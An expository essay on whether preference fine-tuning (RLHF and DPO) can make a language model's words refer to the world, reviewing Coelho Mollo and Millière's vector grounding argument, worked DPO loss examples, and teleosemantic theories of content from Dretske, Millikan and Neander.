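# Can preference fine-tuning make a language model's words refer to the world?

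## The grounding problem for language models

Large language models are neural networks trained on a vast body of human writing to produce text. When one of them outputs "Paris is the capital of France", a reader takes "Paris" to refer to a city. Philosophers dispute whether the word in the output refers to that city on its own or only because a reader connects the two.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model can refer to the world by itself. In their April 2023 preprint, they singled out models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human judgments of a model's answers steer its further training. They have since extended the argument to other ways of training on human preferences. They also argue, more tentatively, that learning to predict text may sometimes be enough. The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Philosophy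 and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026. The grounding problem is older than language models, and understanding why it arises again for them takes some knowledge of how they work.

### How the models work and how developers train them

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that defines a point in a space of many dimensions. Each layer of the network transforms these vectors based on the other tokens in the passage, and the last layer yields a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's internal states are the patterns of numerical activity between input and output. A claim that a model represents Paris is a claim about these patterns.

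In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network receives passages from a corpus of hundreds of billions of words and predicts each next token. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's parameters, the strengths of its connections, to make that token more probable in that context. Tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that are close together. This fits the distributional hypothesis, an idea from 1950s linguistics that one can infer a word's meaning from the words that occur around it. A model at this stage continues text, so if given a question, it may well produce three more, because quizzes and exam papers list questions one after another.

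Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model to reproduce suitable responses to a set of instructions. In preference fine-tuning, human raters then compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and further training makes responses of the preferred kind more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this through a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict the raters' verdicts, while direct preference optimization trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Raters may judge responses by helpfulness, harmlessness or factual accuracy. Factual accuracy matters most for what follows, because a rater who prefers the truer of two answers applies a standard outside the text, whereas pre-training only rewards the model for predicting the next token in an existing text.

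### From the dictionary to the octopus

The psychologist Stevan Harnad posed the original question in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* in 1990, about a different kind of machine from a language model. Much of the artificial intelligence of the time consisted of symbol systems, in which a machine combines arbitrary tokens by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shapes. People can systematically interpret the tokens as standing for things such as horses, and strings of tokens as describing states of affairs, but the rules make no use of that interpretation. John Searle had illustrated the point ten years earlier with his Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces perfect replies by following rules for manipulating Chinese characters. Harnad concluded that the symbols' meaning is parasitic on the meanings in people's heads.

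Harnad illustrated the symbol grounding problem with a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. If someone had to learn Chinese as a second language from it alone, each entry would lead only to other meaningless strings, and the search would never reach what any of them means. Harnad thought this difficult but perhaps not hopeless, because people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar by drawing on a first language and their experience of the world. He thought the task would be impossible for a learner with no first language, and he argued that a purely symbolic machine is in that position. The problem is to explain how symbols that a system handles only by shape can come to refer to things in the world without an interpreter supplying their meaning.

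Language models do not fit the description neatly. Harnad held that neural networks are not symbol systems, because their patterns of connection do not combine according to a formal syntax, and he proposed them as a possible mechanism for linking names to objects. The vectors in a language model are also not arbitrary in the way that symbols are, because a vector's position reflects how people use the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that neither difference connects the vectors to the world. A network that has received only text relates vectors to other vectors, and none of its calculations involve an actual city or horse. They therefore restate the question as the vector grounding problem: how can vectors that a system manipulates only by their numerical values refer to entities and properties in the world, without depending on outsiders' interpretations?

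The best-known case for pessimism is a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it detects statistical patterns well enough to learn to predict how one castaway will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. The octopus can manage small talk. But when the remaining castaway sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, and falls back on a stock compliment. When she reports that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it fails altogether. Bender and Koller gave a similar emergency to GPT-2, a language model from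 2019, and it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

The story makes a prediction about performance and a claim about meaning. The prediction now looks weak, because current models often give sensible replies to questions like the one about the catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. The claim about meaning is still intuitive in their version, because however useful the octopus's messages are, they seem to mean something only because a castaway reads them as English.

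Two details of Bender and Koller's octopus argument limit what it can establish. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke, which requires more than reference does. They also use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings. The octopus therefore represents a model after pre-training, when nobody has yet compared two of its messages and rewarded the true one. Their argument doesn't directly cover preference fine-tuning, and whether its reasoning still applies depends on what such rewards can do.

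### Intrinsic and extrinsic meaning

Ants crossing a patch of sand may happen to leave a trail in the shape of a word. A passer-by can read the word, but its meaning is extrinsic because it depends on an outside interpreter. Meaning is intrinsic when it does not depend on one. As Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term, intrinsic meaning can still depend on other things outside the system. When a person says "Paris", the word may owe its reference to facts about France, history and other speakers, but its meaning is intrinsic as long as no outside interpreter has to supply it. If a model's output has intrinsic meaning, a user can misinterpret it, just as one person can misinterpret another.

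The grounding problem doesn't arise for a photocopier, because the copy keeps the meaning that the author gave the original. But language models mostly generate sentences that no one has written before, so a reader can't rely on a particular author's meaning.

Coelho Mollo and Millière take the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" from Harnad but draw the line between them in a different place, which helps their case. For Harnad, the symbols in a book lack intrinsic meaning because their meaning derives from what is in people's heads. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, the sentences people produce have intrinsic meaning even though it derives from the speakers' beliefs and intentions. They allow intrinsic meaning to depend on a source, but not on an interpreter. This difference matters because a language model takes nearly everything from human sources. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language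 Models* (2025) takes a stricter view. It concludes that models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it, because the text they work on already holds meaning and any grounding available comes from humans. Someone could accept that description and still hold that the outputs mean something without a reader. The claim about preference fine-tuning concerns independence from readers, so it should be judged by that standard.

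### Five notions of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five senses in which cognitive scientists and engineers use "grounding." A system can be grounded in one sense but not in another.

Referential grounding is whatever connects a representation to the thing or property in the world that it is about. The word "Paris" is connected to the city in this way, and arguably so is a map of Paris. "The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that the other four notions of grounding it distinguishes either link representations to other representations or assume the connection that needs explaining.

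Sensorimotor grounding ties a word or concept to representations of perception and movement. In a person's mind, the word "football" may connect to the sight of a pitch, the sound of a struck ball and the movement of kicking. Harnad's own solution is of this kind. He proposed that elementary symbols get their meaning from two kinds of sensory representation: internal analogues of the shapes that objects cast on the senses, and detectors for the features that distinguish, say, horses from anything they might be confused with. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that linking a word to an inner image does not explain how the image comes to be about anything. If the answer is that the image resembles the object, then the resemblance connects the system to the world, and the link between word and image only extends that connection to the word.

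Relational grounding places a word in a network of other words. Learning that bachelors are unmarried males partly fixes the meaning of "bachelor" through its links to "unmarried" and "male". Language models plausibly have a great deal of this grounding, since pre-training on word patterns is well suited to picking it up. It is also what the dictionary offers. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow one exception: the meaning of "and" may consist entirely in the inferences it licenses, so a model that has mastered those inferences may have the word's full meaning. This exception does not extend to words like "Paris", which, unlike "and", name something in the world.

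Communicative grounding is how speakers reach a common understanding, for example by asking each other to repeat a garbled remark. It helps two people check that they mean the same thing by "the bank", but each must already mean something by it. Epistemic grounding ties language to a store of information, such as the medical rules and facts that MYCIN, a 1970s expert system, searched to diagnose blood infections. The entries in such a store are themselves strings of symbols, so we still have to explain what makes them about bacteria.

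Coelho Mollo and Millière eliminate the other four notions of grounding quickly, partly because of how they define them. They describe sensorimotor grounding, for example, as a link between two sorts of representation, so it can hardly connect either to the world. Harnad, however, thought the connection was secured by a causal chain that runs from horses, through their projections on the retina, to lasting changes in the perceiver. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this chain and reply that it is part of referential grounding. Their argument therefore shows that none of the other four notions is sufficient for reference by itself, but not that a language model could refer without them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly argues that reference in language models, if it is possible, will not bypass relational structure. The two positions are compatible, since the network of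 relations among words could be how an internal state comes to carry information about Paris.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, opposes the wider argument but agrees that only referential grounding bears on the problem. He objects that a list of conditions for referential grounding only describes grounding and doesn't produce it. That general objection would apply to any theory, since a theory of digestion doesn't digest food either. A theory of reference only has to be right about when reference occurs. Cojocariu's more specific objections to the conditions themselves are stronger.

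### What the claim leaves out, and what it must pass

The claim does not attribute understanding to language models. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges in the visual scene, and on the theories that Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on, their activity represents edges, though nobody supposes that such a neuron understands what an edge is. In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that having states with representational content does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. A commenter on the post objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. This is consistent with the claim, but it raises a fair question about what a state needs beyond correlation to represent something.

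The claim also doesn't require a model to be reliable. A false sentence about Paris is still about Paris, or it could not be false of Paris. Nor is grounding meant to explain how well models perform. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models might be just as successful without referential grounding. Perhaps they might, but Coelho Mollo and Millière treat the quality of an output as separate from whether it has intrinsic meaning.

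What remains is a claim about certain internal states and the words they help to produce, and it has to pass four checks.

1. There must be an informational link between the internal state and the thing it is supposed to be about. A model trained on text has had no contact with Paris, so any link runs through the people who wrote about the city.

2. The state must have the function of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire, yet smoke cannot be mistaken. A representation can, and theories of content in this family explain the difference by what a state is supposed to do, given the evolution or learning that produced it.

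3. The function must concern the right object. Suppose that a rater wrongly believes Sydney to be the capital of Australia and prefers the answer that names it. Training then rewards the error. The states that training favours may therefore have the function of tracking facts, or raters' beliefs about the facts, or simply whatever earns reward.

4. There must be a path from states to words. An internal state could be about Paris and have no influence on the sentence that the model goes on to produce. For the word "Paris" in that sentence to refer by itself, the state has to help bring the word about, and in such a way that the word takes on what the state is about.

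## The argument from preference fine-tuning, step by step

In preference fine-tuning, a rater might see the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and have to choose between the answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney". A rater who knows the answer and judges by factual accuracy will prefer the first. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) both use such choices to change the network, but in different ways.

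### From a rater's choice to a changed model

In RLHF, the reward model gives every response a score. Write r_w for the score of the preferred ("winning") response and r_l for the score of the rejected ("losing") one. The reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater prefers the winner is

σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 0.5 gives 0.62, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Developers train the reward model by raising this probability for the choices that raters made. Only the difference between two scores matters, so a score on its own does not measure truth or quality.

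The language model then generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the model during tuning and π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, usually the version that has already had instruction tuning. The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses y that the tuned model produces. It measures how far the model has moved from the original, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, the model could start producing strange text that happens to score well. People read few of the responses at this stage, so the raters' judgments affect the language model only through what the reward model has learned from them.

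DPO does without the reward model, thanks to a piece of algebra. The objective above has a known best solution: multiply the original probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging that solution shows that the reward of a response equals β times log(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The constant disappears when one reward is subtracted from another. Developers can therefore put these log-ratios in place of the rewards in the preference formula, and train the language model directly on the raters' choices by minimizing

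loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)) ] ),

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one, each given the prompt.

### The Canberra pair

Suppose β = 0.1. At the start the tuned model and the original are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.693. Suppose also that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the Canberra sentence and −3 for the Sydney sentence. The difference is 5, multiplying by β gives 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.622, and the loss has fallen to 0.474. If the original model gave the two sentences probabilities of 0.10 and 0.06, the tuned model gives them about 0.74 and 0.003. The odds of Canberra over Sydney have grown by a factor of e^5, or about 148.

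The two sentences are the same up to the last word. Since the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the shared words cancel in the subtraction. The result depends only on the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is", so the training signal comes only from the word that makes one sentence true and the other false.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, which DPO widens. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would therefore give the same loss of 0.474, even though both sentences would have become less probable than before. The formula also has no term for Australia or for truth. If a misinformed rater had chosen Sydney, the same calculation would have favoured Sydney. If the world has any influence on the update, it comes through the rater's reason for choosing.

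### What the update strengthens

Each training step on a pair changes the network's parameters in the direction

β σ(−m) [ ∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l) ],

where m is the quantity inside σ in the loss, and ∇ stands for the direction of change that would raise a log-probability fastest. The step adjusts each connection according to how much the adjustment would favour Canberra over Sydney. A connection that supports both answers equally stays as it was. The multiplier β σ(−m) is 0.05 at the start and 0.038 once m has reached 0.5, so a pair has less influence as the model learns to separate its two responses.

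Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim is about internal states, but the training step changes parameters. Those parameters determine which patterns of activity a prompt produces and how much those patterns affect the next token. Training therefore "retains" a state when the network keeps producing that pattern in similar contexts, and "strengthens" it when the pattern comes to affect the next token more.

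Nobody could tell from one pair which state the training had strengthened. The step might have reinforced a bare association between the words "Australia" and "Canberra", a general tendency to avoid a country's most famous city, or a state that carries information about which city is the capital. A large set of pairs distinguishes between these possibilities because training adds up the pairs' effects. Avoiding famous cities helps with Canberra over Sydney and Ankara over Istanbul but hurts with Paris over Lyon, so the gains and losses partly cancel. A state that correlates with being the capital helps every time. This is idealized, since a large network might also memorize each answer separately, but something like it has to happen if training is to favour states for the information they carry.

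Such a state may come from pre-training. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) describes a growing consensus that RLHF and related methods reinforce capabilities the model acquired in pre-training rather than produce new ones. It models post-training as learning to route each query to a suitable circuit, a part of the network that pre-training already built. This is a simplifying assumption for a mathematical analysis, and the paper acknowledges that the mechanisms are actively debated. If it is roughly right, fine-tuning mostly changes when the network uses a state and how much the state affects the answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because natural selection also works on existing variation. But for their argument to work, fine-tuning must be part of the reason the network still uses the state.

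### The premises

Coelho Mollo and Millière call this their "argument from post-training" in the June 2025 revision of their preprint. Post-training is everything that developers do to a model after pre-training. The argument can be set out in five premises.

1. A language model has the *proximate function* of predicting the next token, and success at this depends on language alone. A model can also have an *ultimate function*, a broader task that it carries out by means of next-token prediction, and success at that task can depend on the world.

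2. In preference fine-tuning, raters rank responses by standards that include factual accuracy.

3. Tuning on these rankings retains some internal states because they help the model to produce accurate answers.

4. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is. The success of those states therefore depends on the world too, and they acquire the function of carrying information about it.

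5. When such states cause an output, the output refers to what the states are about.

If all five hold, some outputs of preference-tuned models refer to the world whether or not anybody reads them.

The distinction in the first premise also applies to ordinary activities. Someone who writes down a friend's phone number is putting one digit after another, but she succeeds only if the number reaches her friend. Once preference fine-tuning begins, "prediction" is a slightly misleading name for a language model's proximate function. In pre-training, there is an actual next token to predict. When a model generates its own response during RLHF, there is no such token, and the score is the only standard. This helps the argument, because a response no longer succeeds by matching an existing text.

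Coelho Mollo and Millière rely more on preference fine-tuning than on instruction tuning because instruction tuning only gives the model responses to reproduce, while preference fine-tuning trains it to distinguish better responses from worse ones. This contrast is less sharp than it looks. If the person who wrote a target response took care to make it true, its truth is part of why it is in the training set, so a defender of the argument could say that instruction tuning also favours states that help with accuracy. The influence of the standard of accuracy is still easier to see in preference fine-tuning, because the rejected answer may be just as fluent as the preferred one and differ from it only in being false.

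Coelho Mollo and Millière say the key premise, which needs a detailed defence, is that training can select internal states for roles beyond language. The difficulty is mainly with the word "because" in the third premise. A state might make the model add "I'm not certain, but" to its answers. Raters who care about accuracy might well prefer these cautious answers, and training would then retain the state even though it carries no information about Australia. Contributing to accuracy is therefore not enough to make a state be about a particular thing. In the published abstract, Coelho Mollo and Millière require both an informational link to that thing and the function of carrying that information.

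Although raters judge only sentences and never see what happens inside the network, an internal state could get a function by contributing to sentences that raters prefer, provided that this contribution explains why training kept the state. Selection often works indirectly in this way. On the account of functions that Coelho Mollo and Millière use, hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts, by pumping blood, helped animals survive and reproduce. Selection acted on the whole animal, and the heart got its function from its contribution to the animal's success.

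*Are language models rational?* (2024) makes a parallel argument for a stronger conclusion, that fine-tuning can turn a model's internal states into beliefs. It argues that the reward can include truthfulness, that internal states can be selected for contributing to it, and that truth thereby becomes part of the standard by which those states are correct or incorrect. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that the states become beliefs. The two arguments also differ over what fine-tuning adds. *Are language models rational?* allows that a pre-trained model's states might already represent things without being beliefs. Fine-tuning would then change what the states are for, but not whether they are about anything. A reader could therefore accept nearly all of premises 2 and 3 and still think that reference was present before preference fine-tuning.

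### Objections about the size and simplicity of the mechanism

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it implausible that a "relatively marginal procedure" should decide whether a language model's words have intrinsic meaning. He points out that models are already impressive after pre-training, so if fine-tuning gave their words meaning, that meaning would have to come from something other than what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that preference fine-tuning may add little to a model's abilities, but reply that their argument is not about abilities. Simple organisms can have internal states with intrinsic meaning, and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without having any such states.

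The reply works against the objection as Grindrod states it. The KL penalty is designed to keep the tuned model close to the original, but a small change in behaviour can still come from a new standard of success. However, the argument may apply to only a small share of the model's states. Fine-tuning gives a state a new function only if it affected whether that state survived, and a model deals with far more topics than any set of preference pairs can cover.

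In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's Brains Blog post about their paper, Wojciech Kryszak asks how preference fine-tuning differs from tuning a PID controller, a common device for keeping a quantity such as temperature steady. Engineers tune the controller's internal settings so that it behaves successfully, and in both cases people judge the success. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the difference need not be deep. If engineers keep a controller's internal signal because it carries information about temperature, and the controller uses that information, then the signal may represent temperature in the same undemanding sense. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject the theory.

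The argument also implies that connecting a language model to a robot does not by itself make the model's words refer to the world. In the 2023 version of their preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, in which a language model breaks down a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot moves among real apples, but the language model isn't trained on whether the robot succeeds. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore conclude that the robot's body contributes nothing to the model's reference. They contrast SayCan with an agent that Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual room in 2020. The agent looked at an unfamiliar object and received a text such as "This is a dax". It was later told to pick up a dax, and its training rewarded it for picking up the right object. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this agent's states refer to the objects in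 its virtual world. The comparison draws attention to the kind of success that training responds to, rather than the kind of input a system receives.

### Why hallucination does not refute the argument

Language models often state falsehoods fluently, which people call hallucination. A model that does this may still be in touch with the facts, because a representation, unlike smoke as a sign of fire, can be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing in which a few notched shapes make people see the edges of a triangle that nobody has drawn. Neurons in the visual cortex can respond as if an edge were present, and so misrepresent the drawing. They can misrepresent it only because they have the function of detecting edges.

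Suppose a tuned model outputs "The capital of Australia is Sydney". If the state behind the word "Sydney" has the function of carrying information about which city is the capital, that state has failed at its function and the sentence is a false statement about Australia. A pre-trained model could output the same sentence as a good prediction, for instance in a story about a schoolboy who fails his geography test. So the standard that makes the tuned model's answer an error has to come from that model's history. Users calling the answer wrong does not establish that standard, because they could be applying their own.

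Frequent errors don't settle the matter either. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that an animal may do best with a predator detector that gives many false alarms, because missing a single predator could be fatal. Most of its alarms might be wrong, but they would still be about predators, because detecting predators is why the detector exists. A high error rate could still be indirect evidence against the argument if it showed that fine-tuning doesn't tend to favour accurate answers. There would then be little reason to think that fine-tuning had retained any state because it helped to produce such answers.

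On this argument, some hallucinations may not be misrepresentations. When a model invents a court case, it may have no internal state whose function is to track that case, because the case doesn't exist. Other words in the same sentence, such as the name of a real judge, may still refer. The argument applies to each internal state separately, so a sentence can be only partly grounded.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

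Coelho Mollo and Millière also count helpfulness and harmlessness among the standards of preference fine-tuning, and the argument extends to these to the extent that they also depend on the world. Instructions for bleeding a radiator are helpful only if they match how radiators work. Advice to mix bleach with ammonia is harmful because the mixture gives off toxic gas. If training retains a state because it helps the model give working instructions or avoid recommending dangerous mixtures, the success of that state depends on how radiators work or how chemicals react.

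The extension is weaker than the original argument in three ways. Raters usually judge instructions by reading them and seldom try them, so a response can win by sounding practical. Some judgments of harmlessness concern rudeness or tone, and a state that keeps the model polite needn't carry information about anything the response mentions. Finally, the state that leads a model to refuse a request may well track a danger in the world, but no word in "I can't help with that" refers to that danger.

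In their 2023 discussion of SayCan, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that factual statements and goals have opposite "directions of fit". A statement succeeds if it matches the world, whereas a goal succeeds if someone changes the world to match it. They suggest that goals might supply a more complicated standard of their own, but leave the idea for further work. Helpfulness often involves both kinds of success. A good recipe has to be right about eggs, and following it has to produce an omelette. The argument as it stands covers the recipe's factual accuracy, but it would need the further theory to cover the result.

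### How the argument developed

An important part of the idea appeared before ChatGPT, in the philosopher Patrick Butlin's *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021). Butlin asked whether systems that deal with the world only through text could have the concepts that human languages express. He argued that language models cannot represent concrete objects, because they perform only linguistic tasks. He thought chatbots were better candidates, because they may perform tasks that concern the world outside language, and they could acquire the concepts they need from human speakers without perceiving anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite him on the question they consider central, whether a model's history connects it to the right sort of thing. Preference fine-tuning lets them say that a language model can have the kind of task Butlin required.

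In their April 2023 preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that RLHF "measures LLMs against the world", a phrase that omits the raters who do the measuring. The preprint discusses in-context learning at greater length than the later version does. In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. For example, if the prompt pairs colour words with numerical colour codes, the model may learn to supply the code for a new colour word, and whether that code is right depends on the colour. They concede that anything learned this way is lost when the session ends.

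The June 2025 revision reorganized the case into two arguments, one from post-training and a more cautious one from pre-training. It covered DPO as well as RLHF, and it changed the account of how states get their functions. In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière had written that, on some prominent theories, learning is enough for a state to have a function and selection is not essential. In the revision, they described training as "a form of selection – through learning" that stabilizes the roles of internal states. This wording is more specific because it says what is selected, but it is also harder to establish because it requires that training keep particular states for what they contribute. They revised the paper again in December 2025, and the peer-reviewed article came out on 27 February 2026.

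In their Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière briefly restate the fine-tuning argument and call it their most straightforward one. Their general condition is that a state must have been selected because the information it carried helped the *system* persist or reproduce. But when they apply this condition to language models, the *state* is what persists through training, and the information matters to success in the task. A model that gives better answers but doesn't last longer or get copied more as a result can satisfy the second formulation without satisfying the first.

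They also raise questions that the article does not settle. Many current systems combine a language model with search, external memory and tools, and it is unclear whether the content in such a system belongs to the model, to another component or to the whole system. They also ask whether theories of representation developed for animals are the best ones for artificial networks. Finally, they take seriously the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept, because the pressures that shaped them were so unlike ours. For example, a state strengthened by thousands of pairs about capitals might be about a real feature of cities that no human word exactly expresses. That feature might coincide with being a capital in nearly every country, but not in the Netherlands, where the capital is Amsterdam and the government sits in The Hague.

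## Choosing a theory of content to judge by

An internal state that fine-tuning has strengthened on thousands of preference pairs about capitals might be about capitals, some neighbouring feature of cities, or only the wording of the prompt. Deciding between these requires a theory of content, which explains what makes an internal state about one thing and not another. Philosophers developed several such theories with animals in mind. The differences between them can change the answer for a language model, although Coelho Mollo and Millière treat the theories as agreeing on the essentials and differing in emphasis, which is fair for many animal cases.

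### Why correlation is not enough

The simplest proposal is that a state is about whatever it correlates with. Tree rings correlate with a tree's age, so they carry information about it. Philosophers often measure such information as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another (Mann and Pain, *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, 2021).

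Suppose a quiz lists two cities for each country and asks which is the capital. The capital is listed first half the time, and a state inside a model has two settings, "first" and "second". If the setting matches the right answer every time, it carries one bit of information about the answer. If it matches nine times in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits. It carries the same amount if it matches only once in ten, because anyone who knew the pattern could reverse it. Since the amount of information is the same whether the setting is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, it can't be used to identify mistakes.

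Correlations are also too common, since every effect carries some information about its causes. A state that correlates with which city is Australia's capital will also correlate with the word "Canberra" in encyclopaedias, the wording of the prompt and what most raters believe. If correlation were enough for content, the state would be about all of these.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates error with someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The state in the person's brain has a target, the paper, and a content, cat, and the person is wrong because the two don't match. If the state were instead about whatever causes it, it would be about cats or windblown paper, because windblown paper sometimes causes it too, and the person would have made no mistake.

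### Functions that come from selection

A function can supply the missing standard, because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. The pineal gland's function is to secrete the hormone melatonin, and a damaged gland that secretes none still has that function. This claim describes what the gland is for and doesn't imply that anyone ought to repair it.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that Z is the function of X if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Pumping blood meets both conditions for the heart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two problems with this definition. First, a gland too damaged to produce melatonin fails Wright's first condition, so producing melatonin would not be its function and the gland could not count as malfunctioning. Second, if a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from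 letting go, his grip lets the current through and persists because it does so. The definition would wrongly make letting current through the function of his grip.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, two of the main theorists of content, define functions by selection instead. On this selected-effects view, a thing's function is the effect for which selection kept earlier things of its type. The damaged gland has a function because of its ancestors, but the man's grip has none because no selection process favoured it. Neander's 1991 definition for physiology refers to genes and reproductive success, which a neural network doesn't have, but Fred Dretske and David Papineau let learning confer functions too. The second of the four checks covers whether gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's parameters, is the right sort of selection.

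Functions can also change. A penguin's flippers descend from limbs that selection once favoured for flight, but flying is no longer their function. Some theorists therefore hold that a thing's function depends on recent selection. This view supports the fine-tuning argument, because a state that pre-training built for predicting text could acquire a new function later. But it also requires that recent selection acted on the state, even if only by removing changes that would have damaged it.

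### The frog and the pellet

PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* gives indeterminacy as the main objection to theories that explain content by function. For example, a frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. In its pond most of these are flies, and catching them helped frogs survive. This history doesn't settle whether the frog's visual system has the function of detecting flies, food, or small, dark, moving things, because in the pond these were nearly always the same objects. When the frog snaps at a pellet, it misrepresents the pellet if its visual state is about flies or food, but if the state is about small, dark, moving things, the frog represents the pellet correctly even though it gets no food.

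Each answer has defenders. In explaining Millikan's theory, Mann and Pain count the frog's signal as true when the moving dot is a fly and false when it is a shadow. Williams reports a similar view from Nicholas Shea in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). Frogs kept the disposition to snap because the things they caught were flies, or at least food, and the size and color of those things contributed nothing to that. Neander gives the other answer, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024): a toad in the same position represents small, dark, moving objects. Cojocariu writes as if teleosemantics in general implies that the frog misrepresents the pellet, but on Neander's account the animal makes no such mistake.

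Coelho Mollo and Millière set the problem aside because they regard worries about determinate content as metaphysical, and as misguided once theories of content are treated as scientific theories meant to explain things. That may be right for the frog, since a biologist can explain its snapping without choosing between "fly" and "food". For a language model, the counterpart of "small, dark and moving" is a pattern of words. Their view is harder to accept there, because the grounding problem is whether a state is about a pattern of words or about a city.

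Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads and most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but as good as ever if its task is to predict what people write. Since the output is the same in both cases, judging it requires a theory of what the model's states are for.

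### What the four theories require

When a preference-tuned model is given "The capital of Australia is", its earlier layers may produce a state that its later layers turn into a high probability for "Canberra".

On Dretske's 1981 account, as Goldstein and Levinstein present it, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given particular background conditions, the state makes it certain. The state represents whatever information it carries at the end of a learning period, and it misrepresents if it later occurs when the thing is not so. Fine-tuning is a learning period with a definite end, when developers stop changing the parameters. But few states in a language model are likely to meet the demand for certainty, because models still make factual errors when training stops. Dretske's later work appeals instead to the functions that states acquire through conditioning. On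 that version, a state is about the capital if fine-tuning gave it influence over the next word because it carried information about which city is the capital. This is close to Coelho Mollo and Millière's own formula.

In Millikan's theory, a signal's content depends on how the signal is used. Mann and Pain describe the theory in terms of a signal passing between a sender and a receiver that have adapted to each other. A honeybee that has found food dances, and the watching bees fly where the dance directs them. Their function is to reach the food, and the dance guides them there by corresponding to its location. That correspondence gives the dance its truth condition. In a tuned model, the earlier layers are the natural sender and the later layers the natural receiver, and training adjusts both together. If the later layers have the function of producing true answers, then raising the probability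 of "Canberra" succeeds only if Canberra is the capital of Australia, and that is what the state passed between the layers represents. But the later layers' function might instead be to please a rater. One could also treat the reader as the receiver, but the content would then depend on what readers do with the words, and it would be less clear that the model refers by itself.

The check for an informational link matters less on Millikan's theory, because a state gets its content from the correspondence it is supposed to have and doesn't need to be a reliable sign of anything. Mann and Pain point out that a signal can even be true by accident, when the sender misfires and the world happens to match. Some match is still necessary in practice, since a signal that never matched the world would hardly have helped the receiver succeed.

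For Neander, a state's content is the feature of the environment that the system producing it has the function of responding to. The earlier layers of a language model respond to tokens, such as the word "Australia" in the prompt, so on the most direct reading the state is about wording. But Neander's theory was made for perception, and an extension of it might help. According to an abstract by Lance Balthazar on PhilArchive, Peter Schulte extends the theory so that visual states represent the colours and shapes of distant objects rather than the light reaching the eye. Schulte relies on perceptual constancy. For example, a tomato looks red at noon and at dusk, although the light it reflects is different. A state in a model might show a similar constancy if it stayed the same when someone reworded the question or asked it in French. It would then be hard to argue that the state was about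 any one wording. But it could still be about something the wordings share, such as a topic in human writing, so the extension doesn't by itself show that the state is about the city.

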